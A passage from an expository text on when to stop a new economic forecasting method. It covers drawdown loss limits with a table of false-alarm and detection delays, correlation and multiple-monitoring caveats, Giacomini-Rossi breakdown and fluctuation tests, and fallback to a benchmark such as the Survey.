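| Limit, in standard deviations | Average wait for a false alarm | Average delay if it then loses 0.3 a quarter | Average delay if it then loses 1 a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 quarters | 6 quarters | 2.7 quarters |
| 3 | 48 quarters | 9 quarters | 3.7 quarters |
| 4 | 100 quarters | 12 quarters | 4.7 quarters |
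| 6 | 380 quarters | 18 quarters | 6.7 quarters |

A limit of 2 stops a good method about once in five years. A limit of 4 stops one about once in 25 years, but takes three years to detect a mild deterioration. This delay does little harm, because a method only slightly worse than the benchmark loses little in that time. The rule limits the accumulated loss, which at the stop is close to the limit plus part of the final quarter's loss. A limit of 3 or 4 seems reasonable for quarterly forecasts.

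Gains in neighbouring quarters can be more strongly correlated than the formula assumes, and false alarms then come much sooner than in the table. The Survey's gains for inflation after 2021 had a correlation of 0.82 between neighbouring quarters. False alarms also become more likely as a user monitors more combinations of target and horizon. With a dozen combinations, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 46%. Long horizons also delay detection. If a year-ahead forecast issued today is wrong, the loss won't show up for four quarters, and by then the user will have issued several more like it.

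A method's past drawdowns help set the loss limit but are a poor guide to which method will fail. For forecasts of GDP growth one quarter ahead up to 2019, Goulet Coulombe reports extremely small maximum drawdowns for kernel ridge regression and the Survey, and much larger ones for neural networks and especially TabPFN. After the pandemic, TabPFN did better than the Survey on the same target.

Formal tests can support the chart. In 2009, Giacomini and Rossi proposed a test for forecast breakdown, which occurs when a method's errors on new data are larger than its errors on the fitting data would suggest. In 2010 they proposed the fluctuation test, which tracks the accuracy of one method relative to another. It calculates a Diebold-Mariano statistic over a moving window and compares the largest value with a stricter threshold, to allow for the search over many windows. When the window covers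 30% of the evaluation period, the two-sided 5% threshold is about 3, instead of the usual 1.96.

The two tests can give different results, and the right response depends on which one detects a problem. In an inflation surge, a method's errors may triple while the benchmark's quadruple. That is a breakdown, but returning to the benchmark would make the forecasts worse, so it is better to widen the published range of uncertainty. If the method's errors stay the same while the benchmark's halve, there is no breakdown, but the user should probably switch to the benchmark. Both tests are designed to be run once on a finished sample. Rerunning them every quarter with the same thresholds would produce too many false alarms, so the drawdown rule is better for routine monitoring and the tests for an annual review.

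The plan should also cover what happens after the new method is stopped. The simplest course is to publish only the benchmark's forecast, keep running the new method unpublished, and publish its forecasts again only after it passes a new trial. Switching between the two after a few good or bad months is unlikely to help, since picking the recent best models brought no consistent gain in the European COVID-19 forecasts. That result is also a reason to keep the limit fairly wide, so that severe failures trigger the rule but ordinary variation in a working method's accuracy does not.
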